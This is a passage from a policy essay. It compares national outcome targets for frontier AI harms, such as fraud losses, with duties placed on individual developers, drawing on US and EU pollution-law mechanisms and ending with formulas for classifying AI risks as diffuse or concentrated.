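# National Outcome Standards and Developer-Level Compliance for Frontier AI

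## What a national outcome standard is, and how it differs from a duty on a developer

Governments can regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at two levels. A national outcome standard is a target or ceiling that a government sets for some result in the country as a whole, such as the money people lose to fraud in a year or the yearly probability of a catastrophe. It applies no matter who causes the result. A developer-level duty is a legal obligation that one AI developer can meet or breach by its own conduct, such as an obligation to test a model before releasing it. Pollution law has long used both, with national standards for air quality and limits on what each factory may emit.

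Fraud illustrates the difference between a national outcome standard and a duty on a developer. Criminals use AI models to write persuasive messages, imitate voices and keep up conversations with many victims at once. Suppose a country caps its total losses from such fraud at £1 billion a year. The cap is a clear national goal, but no developer can comply with it. A developer knows something about how customers use its own models but very little about how criminals use a competitor's. The total also depends on how quickly banks stop suspicious payments and how many fraudsters the police catch. Losses might pass £1 billion even if one developer withdrew its models from the country, and in a good year they might stay below it even if that developer removed every safeguard. A court therefore could not sensibly find that the developer had obeyed or broken the cap.

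A company can obey only a narrower rule than a national outcome standard. The law might require it to test, before release, how readily a model helps with a scam, or to close the accounts of users who keep asking for such help. A court can judge whether the company did these things without knowing the national total for scams.

### Who the frontier developers are, and how their models reach people

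Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Definitions of "frontier" vary. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems, while *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Legislators need criteria that are easier to check, so they use the amount of computing power that goes into training, or a company's revenue or spending. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* counts roughly five frontier labs.

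Developers' models reach the public by several routes, each giving the developer less control than the last. When people use the developer's own chatbot, the developer handles every request and can refuse it or suspend the user. Many people instead use the model through another company's product. That company, the deployer, sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the developer may see the requests without knowing who is behind them or what happens to the answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

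Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose models to knives. The same kitchen knife can dice a tomato or fend off an intruder, and the good or harm depends on how it is used. The comparison suits fraud rather well, because a thief's message asking a customer to confirm an address may be worded identically to a bank's honest one. Users can also get round a model's refusals with carefully worded requests, known as jailbreaking.

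A developer can influence national outcomes by deciding what its model refuses, who gets access and whether to publish the weights. Coglianese and Crum accept that developers can observe a broad range of foreseeable uses, even though nobody can anticipate all of them. But some part of any national outcome is outside a developer's control, and a duty that ignored this would make the company liable for other people's crimes.

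### Three kinds of duty

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by whether the law intervenes at the planning, action or output stage of a firm's work. Intervening at each stage creates a different kind of duty.

A performance-based duty applies to outputs, requiring a measured result and leaving the method to the firm. Cary Coglianese gives the example of medicine bottles in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. US regulators required containers that met a standard for child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but adults also struggled to open the bottles, and many left them open afterwards, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to write a standard that also covered adult access. An AI counterpart might require a model to refuse 99 out of 100 requests in a fixed set of attempted scams. Tests like this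 can work well for AI with a narrow job. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think it reasonable to put an AI-assisted car brake through the same test as any other brake. They expect far more trouble with general-purpose models, because the outputs of concern are often too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor.

A technology-based duty applies to a firm's actions. The firm must use particular safeguards, or match the results that the best available safeguards achieve. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, gives the simple example of a rule that a firm install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can check that quickly. For AI, Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method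 in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. They find that such specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. A duty to match the best available results gives a firm more freedom to choose its safeguards, but the regulator bases the required level on what existing safeguards can achieve, and that level may be stricter or laxer than the national target requires.

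Management-based duties apply to planning, and require the firm to write, follow and update a plan for controlling its own risks. American meat and poultry plants have worked under one such system, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), since the Department of Agriculture issued new rules in 1996. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point. It then monitors those points, corrects its procedures when a reading goes over the limit, and keeps records. The plant chooses the limits and methods and needs no prior approval for its plan, but inspectors may review the plan and records and take their own samples.

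Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries in which firms differ widely and regulators find outputs hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits this description. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes this approach, requiring frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted in Retail TouchPoints). A company that writes its own plan can write a weak one, so the US advocacy group ARI (2026) wants minimum federal standards that define when a framework is adequate.

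There is some encouraging evidence that planning works as a form of regulation. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that adopted pollution-planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the HACCP rules. But these results come from industries where inspectors already knew what to look for. The National Academies study that Coglianese presented in 2019 also found little systematic evidence on which regulatory designs work better, so we can't determine the best type of duty for AI from past experience alone.

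A national outcome standard covers everyone's combined results, while a performance-based duty covers the results of one firm. The two can be confused because *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses "outcomes-based" as another name for performance-based regulation. A general duty to avoid harm also applies to each firm separately. For example, an employer with a duty to keep its workplace free from recognised hazards is responsible for that workplace, regardless of the country's total workplace injuries.

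### Why have two levels at all?

The main reason is that every firm can comply while the total gets worse. A simple model of fraud losses makes this visible:

*L* = *v* × (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … ) + *U*

Here *L* is the national loss in a year. For each developer, *n* is the number of requests for help with fraud that its models receive, and *r* is the share they fulfil. The average loss per fulfilled request is *v*, and *U* is the loss that criminals cause with models the duties don't cover, including modified open-weight copies. A performance-based duty like the one above limits only *r*.

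In an invented example, five developers each receive 10 million such requests in a year, and their models fulfil 1 per cent of them, the legal maximum, for a total of 500,000. The next year each developer cuts its rate to 0.5 per cent, but more criminals use the technology and each developer receives 30 million requests, so the total rises to 750,000. Every developer has complied with the law and halved its rate, but the national total has risen by half. A new developer entering the market would raise the total further, as would a rise in *U*. Under a management-based duty, compliance is tied even less closely to the national total, because the law may set no figure even for *r*.

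A national figure can also show that a duty was badly chosen. The medicine bottles passed the test for child resistance, but families were defeating the test's purpose at home. A count of poisoned children might have revealed this, while testing more bottles would not have.

Lori Bennear and Coglianese point out, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, that a regulator can also lower costs by holding the total constant, letting individual limits vary, and asking more of the firms that can reduce harm cheaply. They consider individual limits impractical for pollutants that come from thousands of dispersed sources. This is less of an obstacle with about five frontier developers, but it applies in full to deployers and to everyone running an open-weight copy.

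One objection to a national outcome standard is that nobody is answerable for a total. Britain's fraud target is a fair test of this. In 2023 the Home Office, the interior ministry, published a strategy to cut fraud by 10 per cent from its 2019 level by December 2024. The College of Policing's *Fraud strategy announced* (2023) lists measures including a new national fraud squad and bans on SIM farms, devices that hold many phone cards and can send scam texts in bulk. The government missed the target, according to the law firm CMS's *Stop! What should organisations Think of the new UK Fraud Strategy?* (2026). Missing it put no company in breach of the law, because a policy paper cannot by itself turn a national target into obligations on particular companies. The Labour government that inherited the strategy appointed the country's first fraud minister, who could answer for the figure in Parliament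 but does not run the banks or the phone networks, let alone the AI labs.

CoinGeek's *UK publishes fraud strategy to 2029, tackles crypto, AI risks* (2026) reports Home Office figures that fraud cost £14.4 billion in 2023–24 and that there were more than 4 million offences against individuals in 2025. Those figures include fraud committed without AI, so a ceiling on AI-enabled fraud would first need a way to identify which cases were AI-enabled.

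No government appears to have adopted a numerical national ceiling on harm from AI. The British target is the nearest precedent, but only a loose one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European Union's regime covers a broader range of models, risks and harms than any current US state law, but it still works by placing duties on model providers, which must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

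The objection about answerability is right about a target standing alone. The 10 per cent figure did let outsiders see that the policy had fallen short, which is worth something, but it gave no company a reason to act differently. A government that wants more from a national figure has to connect it to duties that particular developers can meet. The work falls into this order:

1. Sort the risk, by asking whether harm builds up from many small contributions (a diffuse risk) or could come from one failure at one developer (a concentrated risk).
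2. Choose the outcome and set its level.
3. Divide the target among developers, with a margin for error and for sources that no duty covers.
4. Write the duties.
5. Check that developers comply.
6. Correct the scheme when the country misses the target.

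## How pollution law turns a national target into limits on individual sources

The United States has tied national pollution targets to duties on individual companies since the Clean Air Act of 1970. Regulators there and in Europe use five main mechanisms. Ambient air standards set how clean the air must be and let each state decide which sources must cut emissions. Rules for hazardous air pollutants base their limits on the performance of the cleanest plants. Water law sets a total pollution budget and divides it among sources. Emissions trading caps total emissions and lets companies divide them by buying and selling permits. Fleet-average standards limit the average emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells.

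### Ambient air standards and state plans

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. For each one, it reviews the science on harm to health and then sets the limit at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", in the words of the Act. The agency must repeat the review every five years, and a committee of independent scientists advises it. The limit applies to the air of a whole area, so a single factory cannot comply with it or breach it.

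EPA's limit on fine particles, often called soot, is an example of how the agency chooses a number. These particles are 2.5 micrometres across or less and come from fires, engines, power stations, farms and dust. EPA first set an annual limit in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It lowered the limit to 12 about fifteen years later, and to 9 in 2024.

The EPA Administrator has to set the margin of safety by judgement, because no formula produces it. The Supreme Court has described fine particles as harmful at any concentration above zero, so every possible limit leaves some risk. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, recounts how two Administrators reached different answers within four years. In 2020 the scientific advisers disagreed and the Administrator kept the limit at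 12. He stressed the uncertainties in the research and noted that the studies' average concentration was 13.5, above the existing limit. By 2024 there were newer studies, including one with a long-term average of only 9.3, and the advisers agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most of them recommended 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The new Administrator chose 9. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) explains this choice as his judgement of how to weigh the strongest evidence against the uncertainties.

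EPA may not consider cost when it sets a standard. The Supreme Court ruled this unanimously in Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001), according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Issues Decision in Case* (2001). The Clean Air Act directs EPA to protect health, and the Court would not assume that Congress had also allowed the agency to weigh cost without saying so. The D.C. Circuit applies the same reasoning to whether areas can meet the standard, which EPA may consider when it enforces a standard but not when it sets one.

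Keeping cost out of the standard lets the public see what protecting health requires, even if the country is unwilling or unable to pay for it at once. But when a pollutant has no safe level, any limit leaves some people ill, and the regulator has no obvious place to set it. Cost is one of the more natural reasons to choose a limit of 9 over 8, and a regulator who cannot mention it may describe the choice as purely scientific.

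Opponents are still challenging the ban on weighing cost. In November 2025 EPA, under new leadership, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's 2024 limit, partly because the rule had ignored costs. According to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (2026), a spokeswoman put those costs at hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. EPA had earlier estimated that the limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths. The court refused the request in June 2026. Business groups and 25 states then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (28 August 2026).

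### From a limit on the air to a limit on a factory

Turning the number into duties is the states' job. After EPA has identified the areas that exceed a limit, each state has 18 months to submit a plan for its own areas. The federal rules, in the eCFR's *Provisions for Implementation of PM2.5 National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2016), require roughly these steps:

1. Count the emissions from every source in the area in a base year.
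2. Choose control measures that are technologically and economically feasible.
3. Project what the sources will emit by the deadline with those measures in place.
4. Show, with a computer model of the air, that the area will then meet the limit.
5. Set yearly reductions and milestones, and prepare extra measures in case the area falls behind.

The modelling in step 4 connects tons leaving a chimney to micrograms in the air. Models predict relative changes better than exact concentrations, so states usually apply the predicted change to a real measurement. In simplified form:

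*C*ₚ = *C*ₘ × (*M*₂ ÷ *M*₁)

Here *C*ₘ is the concentration measured at the monitor, *M*₁ is the model's figure for the base year, *M*₂ is its figure for the deadline year with the plan in place, and *C*ₚ is the predicted concentration. Suppose a monitor reads 11, and the model gives 10 for the base year and 8 for the deadline year. The prediction is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, just inside the limit of 9. The state then writes the plan's measures into regulations and permits that companies must follow, such as a maximum emission rate for a particular boiler.

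The process is slow. An area normally has until the end of the sixth calendar year after EPA designates it as failing. If it cannot meet the limit by then, EPA reclassifies it as "serious", which brings stricter controls and a deadline at the end of the tenth year, with a possible extension to the fifteenth. These periods have not yet begun for the 2024 limit. A federal court ordered EPA to name the failing areas by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026), but the agency is appealing (Lotshaw, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, 2026). If EPA designates areas in 2027, most failing areas would have until the end of 2033, and the worst might have until the end of 2042, eighteen years after EPA set the limit.

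Sanctions fall on states, mainly for planning failures. Under govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the official text of the Act, a state can face sanctions if it submits no plan or an inadequate one, or doesn't carry out the plan EPA approved. It has 18 months to fix the problem. After that, anyone who wants to build or expand a large source of pollution in the area must secure two tons of reductions elsewhere for every ton the project adds. The eCFR's *Selection of sequence of mandatory sanctions* adds the loss of most federal highway money six months later.

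A state that carries out its plan and still misses the limit faces a milder consequence. It must write a new plan within a year, and an area classed as serious for fine particles must then cut emissions of the particles, or of a gas that forms them, by at least 5 per cent a year. This avoids punishing a state for bad weather or a faulty model, but an area can miss the limit for decades without its government breaking the law.

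EPA has used the sanctions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Missouri v. United States* (1996) summarises a ruling that upheld both kinds against Missouri. But when the agency threatened California's highway funds in 2019, Route Fifty's *EPA Threatens California with Loss of Highway Funds Over Air Quality* (2019) cited experts who said it rarely went so far and had usually helped states improve their plans. EPA may rarely use the sanctions because the threat is enough, or because cutting off a state's road money is too drastic for the threat to be credible.

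The air has become much cleaner under this system. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the states' case, cites EPA data showing that the national average for fine particles fell from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms per cubic metre over the first two decades of the century. State plans caused only part of this drop, because federal vehicle rules and the switch from coal to gas also reduced emissions. The petition also cites EPA's finding that wildland fires produce 44 per cent of fine particles. Factory permits cannot control fires, so a state with many fires has to require larger cuts from its other sources or miss the limit.

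### Dividing the work by cost instead of by contribution

Wind carries pollution across state borders, so a state can fail to meet a standard because of its neighbours. The Act forbids a state's sources to "contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet the standard. EPA then has to decide how much each upwind state must cut its emissions.

EPA's 2011 rule first excluded states that added less than 1 per cent of the limit to the air of every downwind area that exceeded it. For the remaining states, EPA chose a cost per ton and required every reduction that power plants could make at or below that cost. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, holding that each state should cut in proportion to the pollution it sends downwind. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two in EPA v. EME Homer City Generation (2014).

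In a hypothetical case, two upwind states must together cut 200 tons of pollution. State A sends 60 per cent of the pollution, but its plants already have modern filters, and each further ton would cost $3,000 to remove. State B sends 40 per cent and can remove all 200 tons at $500 each. Proportional shares would require 120 tons from A and 80 from B, at a total cost of $400,000. A threshold of $500 a ton would require all 200 tons from B, at a cost of $100,000. The air downwind would be equally clean in both cases if a ton from either state has the same effect there.

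Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, found the cost method both efficient and fair, since it requires more of states that have done less in the past. She also doubted that proportional shares could work, because each upwind state affects several downwind states by different amounts, so the share that suits one downwind state will be wrong for another. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the statute refers to the amount of pollution a state contributes, not the cost of removing it. The majority did rule that EPA could not require more than the downwind areas needed. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit applied that test and found the budgets for 13 states too strict.

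The 2014 decision still stands, but Ohio v. EPA (2024) exposed a weakness in the method. EPA had designed a new ozone rule for 23 states, and court orders had already suspended it in about half of them. The Supreme Court put the rule on hold because EPA had not explained whether the same cost threshold made sense for the remaining states. A regulator that calculates shares for a whole group may have trouble defending them once some members drop out.

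### Hazardous air pollutants

Congress treated the most poisonous air pollutants separately. The 1970 Act told EPA to list them and to limit emissions to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety". For a pollutant that can cause cancer at any dose, a literal reading required zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. EPA also faced a legal deadline to regulate each pollutant it listed, so it listed very few. In twenty years it regulated seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides and inorganic arsenic.

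In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, the D.C. Circuit told EPA to decide what risk was acceptable without considering cost, and then to add a margin of safety, for which it could consider cost. EPA applied this to benzene in 1989. It would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The rule was workable, but EPA still had to estimate, for every chemical and industry, how much people inhaled and how many cancers would follow, and companies and campaigners could dispute each estimate.

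In 1990 Congress reversed the order of work, listing 189 pollutants in the Act and telling EPA to begin with what plants could already achieve. The agency groups large sources by industry and measures their emissions. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 per cent, or of the best five where an industry has fewer than 30 plants. In an industry with 50 smelters, the average of the six cleanest would set the minimum. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA cannot relax these minimums because of cost, but it can consider cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit. Companies can generally meet the limit with any equipment they choose.

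Within eight years of setting a limit, EPA must estimate the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a cancer risk above 1 in a million, the agency must decide whether a tighter limit is necessary to provide an ample margin of safety. It must also check every eight years whether control technology has improved.

The change ended the deadlock because EPA staff could measure emissions from the best plants without first settling how many people the chemical would kill. EPA missed many of its deadlines, but over roughly the next fifteen years it issued nearly a hundred standards covering more than 170 kinds of industrial source. However, if even the best plants in an industry are dirty, the limit will be lax, and nobody learns the effect on health until the later check. The method also has no step that adds up the harm across the country.

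The 1990 structure remains law, but its use for power plants has changed with each administration. Congress told EPA to regulate their toxic emissions only if this was "appropriate and necessary". In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held that those words required the agency to consider cost first. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit explained that this did not undermine Whitman because the two provisions are worded differently. EPA tightened the power-plant limits in 2024. In April 2025, President Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from the new limits for two years, using a clause on national security and unavailable technology. EPA moved to repeal the tighter limits the same year.

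### Water pollution budgets

American water law began with targets for rivers and later had to add duties on individual dischargers. Before 1972, states set quality standards for their waters, but to act when a river fell short, they had to prove which factories or towns along it had caused the problem. They seldom could. The Clean Water Act of 1972 therefore required a permit for every pipe that discharges into a river, with limits based on available technology, and kept the river targets as a second layer.

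Where permits of this kind leave a river or lake too dirty, the state must calculate how much of the pollutant it can take and still meet its standard. The law calls this amount the total maximum daily load, and the state divides it as follows:

total load = permitted sources + unpermitted sources + margin of safety

The permitted sources are mostly pipes from factories and sewage works, and each gets its own share. The unpermitted part covers farm runoff, other diffuse sources and naturally occurring pollution. The Act defines the margin of safety as an allowance for "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality". A state can provide this margin by leaving part of the load unallocated or by making cautious assumptions throughout the calculation.

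Suppose a lake can absorb 1,000 kilograms of phosphorus a year. The state reserves 100 as a safety margin, expects 500 from farms and natural sources, and divides the other 400 between two sewage works, 250 to one and 150 to the other. Those two figures go into the permits, so each operator can tell whether it has complied. If farms and natural sources release 650 instead, and both works discharge their full allowance, the total reaches 1,050. The margin covers 100 of the extra 150 kilograms, but the lake still exceeds its limit while both works comply with their permits.

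Water budgets that fail usually fail this way, because federal law gives EPA no power to require permits for ordinary farm runoff. The largest budget, which EPA set for Chesapeake Bay in 2010, limits nitrogen from six states and the District of Columbia to about 186 million pounds a year. The plan was to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025. Sewage works made large cuts, but reductions from farms and city streets fell behind, and the governments missed the date. In December 2025 they adopted a revised agreement with a 2040 deadline for most of its goals.

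In City and County of San Francisco v. EPA (2025), five Supreme Court justices held that a Clean Water Act permit cannot make a discharger responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into. EPA had put a condition in San Francisco's sewage permit that forbade the city to contribute to any breach of the ocean's water standards. Under the ruling, EPA must work out what a discharger has to do and write that in the permit. Justice Alito observed that the Act gives no way to divide responsibility among several dischargers when the water they share fails to meet the standards. Justice Barrett and three colleagues thought the Act's wording did allow such conditions. The ruling interprets one statute, but the difficulty of holding a single company responsible for a shared result is a general one.

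### Emissions trading

With trading, the regulator sets the total and lets a market divide it among sources. Congress created the best-known American scheme in 1990 to reduce acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants reacts in the air. The goal was to cut annual national emissions to 10 million tons below the 1980 level. EPA issued a fixed number of allowances each year and gave nearly all of them to power plants for free, based on their past fuel use. At the end of the year, every plant had to hand in one allowance for each ton it had emitted.

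If one plant can cut a ton for $200 and another would have to spend $600, both gain when the first makes the cut and sells its spare allowance to the second for $400. Trades like this shift reductions to the plants that can make them most cheaply. The regulator does not have to know any plant's costs, whereas EPA needed them to set its thresholds in the EME Homer City case.

The scheme depended on good measurement, so plants had to install instruments in their chimneys that recorded emissions continuously, and they reported hourly figures to EPA. If a plant emitted more than its allowances covered, it automatically paid $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of the following year's allowances for each of those tons. Allowances mostly cost between $100 and $200 in the 1990s, so plants had little reason to cheat or be careless, and almost all of them complied.

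Emissions from the power plants fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007, three years before the cap reached its final level. The cost was well below early forecasts, partly because of trading and partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap to ship east. The scheme is still in force, but stricter rules and the decline of coal have brought emissions so far below the cap that the scheme no longer has much effect.

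The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which has covered carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, had a harder start. At first each government decided how many allowances to give its companies. Governments lacked reliable records of what those companies emitted and had strong incentives to be generous. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had received more allowances than they needed. The price of allowances halved within weeks and fell almost to zero in 2007. Companies were complying fully with the cap, but it required almost no cuts in emissions. The recession of 2008 then created a second surplus, which reached about 2 billion allowances by 2013.

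The EU corrected the scheme in stages, taking about fourteen years to repair a cap that governments had set without good data. In 2013 it replaced the national totals with a single cap and began to auction most allowances to power companies. Since 2019 a reserve has automatically withheld allowances from auction whenever the surplus is too large. A reform in 2023 made the cap fall faster, so that by 2030 it will be 62 per cent below 2005 emissions. A company that hands in too few allowances pays at least €100 a tonne and still has to hand in the missing ones. By 2024 the sectors in the scheme had cut their emissions to about half the 2005 level, with help from subsidies for renewable energy.

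### Fleet averages

Vehicle standards apply the same flexibility inside one company. The EU sets each carmaker a limit on the average carbon dioxide from the new cars it sells:

*A* = (*n*₁*e*₁ + *n*₂*e*₂ + … ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

Here *n* is the number of cars sold of each model and *e* is that model's emissions in grams per kilometre. A company that sells 100,000 petrol cars at 140 grams and 50,000 electric cars at zero has an average of about 93. It can keep selling large cars if it sells enough clean ones. Companies can also pool their sales, which has let makers of petrol cars pay Tesla to count its electric cars alongside theirs. The penalty is €95 per gram over the limit for each car sold. In 2025, when several manufacturers were likely to miss the new limit, the EU allowed manufacturers to average their results over three years.

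A fleet average gives each company a number it can meet through its own decisions, but it limits the rate of emissions rather than the total. If the company in the example sold twice as many cars in the same proportions, its average would still be 93 and the emissions from its cars would double. People may also drive further when fuel costs less per mile.

Since the 1970s, American fuel-economy standards have applied to each carmaker's fleet average, and companies that beat the standards earn credits they can save or sell. In July 2025 Congress reduced the penalty for missing the standards to zero. Carmakers must still meet the standards by law, but they no longer have a financial reason to do so or to buy another company's credits.

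### Why local hot spots limit trading

A trade leaves total emissions unchanged but moves them from one place to another. This makes no difference to the climate when the gas is carbon dioxide, which spreads through the whole atmosphere, but it matters for many other pollutants. If two factories in different towns each emit 50 tons, and one buys allowances for 40 tons from the other, the total is still 100 tons, but one town now gets 90 tons and the other gets 10.

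In the 1990s, the local regulator in Los Angeles let oil companies earn credits by buying and scrapping old cars. Several companies used the credits to avoid capturing the vapours that escaped when they loaded tankers. The cars' fumes had spread across the whole region, but the vapours, which contained benzene, stayed around the terminals and in the mostly poor neighbourhoods nearby.

Acid rain trading produced fewer problems of this kind than critics had feared, partly because the dirtiest plants could often cut emissions most cheaply and so made the largest reductions. Congress also ensured that no number of allowances would entitle a plant to violate local air standards. Those standards are well suited to catching hot spots because an area's result for fine particles is the reading at its worst monitor, according to the eCFR, so cleaner air elsewhere in the area cannot offset a high reading.

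Courts have restricted trading for the same reason. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit rejected an EPA scheme that let power plants trade freely across the eastern states. The scheme would have reduced total pollution, but it did not require any particular state to stop harming its neighbours. The replacement, the rule at issue in EME Homer City, gave each state its own budget. A state can exceed its budget by a small margin through trading, but its plants must hand in two extra allowances for every ton beyond that margin. Such restrictions protect people in particular places but reduce the savings from trading.

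### What the mechanisms presuppose

All five mechanisms need a measurable quantity, some knowledge of how a source affects the outcome, and enough time to find and correct mistakes. They differ in how much of each they need.

| Mechanism | What the regulator must measure | What it must know about cause and effect | How it corrects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient standard with state plans | Concentrations in the air, and emissions from every important source | How concentrations affect health, and how emissions change concentrations | New plans after a missed deadline; a review of the limit every five years |
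| Limits from the best performers | Emissions from the plants in one industry | Very little at first; the remaining risk later | A risk check within eight years and regular technology reviews |
| Water budget | The pollutant in the water and the discharge from each pipe | How much the water can absorb, and roughly how much comes from unpermitted sources | A margin of safety, then a revised budget |
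| Emissions trading | Every ton from every source in the scheme | That a ton does similar harm wherever it comes from | A lower cap or fewer allowances |
| Fleet average | Emissions per kilometre and sales of each model | How the average relates to total emissions | A stricter average for later years |

Regulators have managed without knowledge of cause and effect more often than without any other requirement, at least for a while. The 1990 rules for hazardous pollutants reduced emissions quickly because they postponed the question of how much harm each chemical did. But limits copied from the best plants do not guarantee any particular national result. Poor measurement has been harder to work around, as the EU found when it issued allowances before it had verified emissions figures.

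Pollution usually gives regulators time to correct a plan that isn't working. Soot shortens lives every year that a standard is late, but regulators can check each year's readings to see whether the plan is working, and a stricter plan can still protect people in later years. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* notes that the 2026 ruling confirms EPA's power to revise a limit early when new science emerges, which helps a little with delays. Even so, the successful schemes took a decade or more to reach their targets, and regulators adjusted most of them along the way. Regulators could not have learned in this way from a harm that happens once and cannot be undone.

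## Deciding whether a risk is diffuse or concentrated

Some AI risks would give regulators years to correct a mistake, as pollution usually does, and some would not. Before choosing a target or writing any duties, a designer therefore has to separate the diffuse risks, which build up from many small contributions, from the concentrated ones, which could come from a single failure or release. Three questions help to tell them apart:

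1. How do the contributions combine?
2. Can the government observe the outcome in time to correct it?
3. Could one developer cause the outcome alone?

A risk is clearly diffuse if developers' contributions to the harm add up, the government gets the figures in time to act, and no developer could cause the harm alone. It is clearly concentrated if one developer could cause the harm alone and the government would find out too late. Some risks fall in between. One developer might cause a harm that is easy to put right, such as a faulty update that takes a popular service offline for a day. Ordinary duties on that developer are enough for such a risk. Other harms have no single cause but show up too late for an annual total to control them. Those risks are still diffuse, but the government has to act on early indicators.

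Whether the government can correct an outcome in time depends on how long it takes to detect the harm (*D*), how long new rules take to work (*A*), and how long the country has before the harm becomes irreversible (*T*). Correction works only if

*D* + *A* < *T*

If fraud figures appear a year late and new duties take two years to work, the country has three bad years but can then recover. Nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps someone build a weapon, and *T* may run out before anyone detects a problem.

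Almost every harm from AI also involves criminals, employers or other users, so "alone" here means that one developer's failure would make the harm possible even if every other developer behaved well.

Severity doesn't distinguish diffuse risks from concentrated ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks on a five-point scale. Dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm averaged 3.49, and so did competition between developers and between states, which no single company causes. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition, with overlapping margins of error. These are opinions, but they suggest that a diffuse risk can worry experts about as much as a concentrated one.

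### How contributions combine

Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good, something a whole community shares, was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other rules matter in practice. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall. Its strength may depend on its builders' total effort, but if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the least effort counts.

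Many AI harms follow the summation rule:

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

Here *H* is the total harm and each *h* is one developer's contribution. Suppose five developers' models contribute £30 million, £25 million, £20 million, £15 million and £10 million to a year's losses, for a total of £100 million. If the largest contributor left the market and nobody took its place, £70 million in losses would remain. A government that wants to cut losses to £80 million can achieve the £20 million reduction through any mix of developers.

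A national total and a price on harm suit risks that depend on developers' combined efforts, because developers that can cut losses more cheaply will cut more. Varian's model of computer reliability supports pricing harm in this case. When efforts add up and everyone chooses freely, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, and the total is too low. A fine equal to everyone else's losses corrects this if it falls on whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply. A price is less suitable where harm is concentrated, as in pollution hot spots.

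A different formula applies when a single failure is enough to cause the harm:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Each *p* is the chance that one developer's failure causes a catastrophe this year, and *P* is the chance of at least one such catastrophe. With five developers at 0.1 per cent each, *P* is about 0.5 per cent. If one of them is at 5 per cent instead, *P* rises to about 5.4 per cent. Even if the other four eliminated their own risks, *P* would still be 5 per cent, so the government needs a limit on every developer.

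The formula assumes failures are independent, but they may not be. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a monoculture, in which one or a few models dominate and a subtle flaw in them spreads everywhere. If all five developers relied on the same safeguard and could fail only together, *P* would drop to 0.1 per cent, but a failure would affect all five at once. A regulator therefore has to consider what developers share as well as how safe each one is.

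The weakest-link rule applies when misusers can choose between models:

*S* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, … , *s*ₙ)

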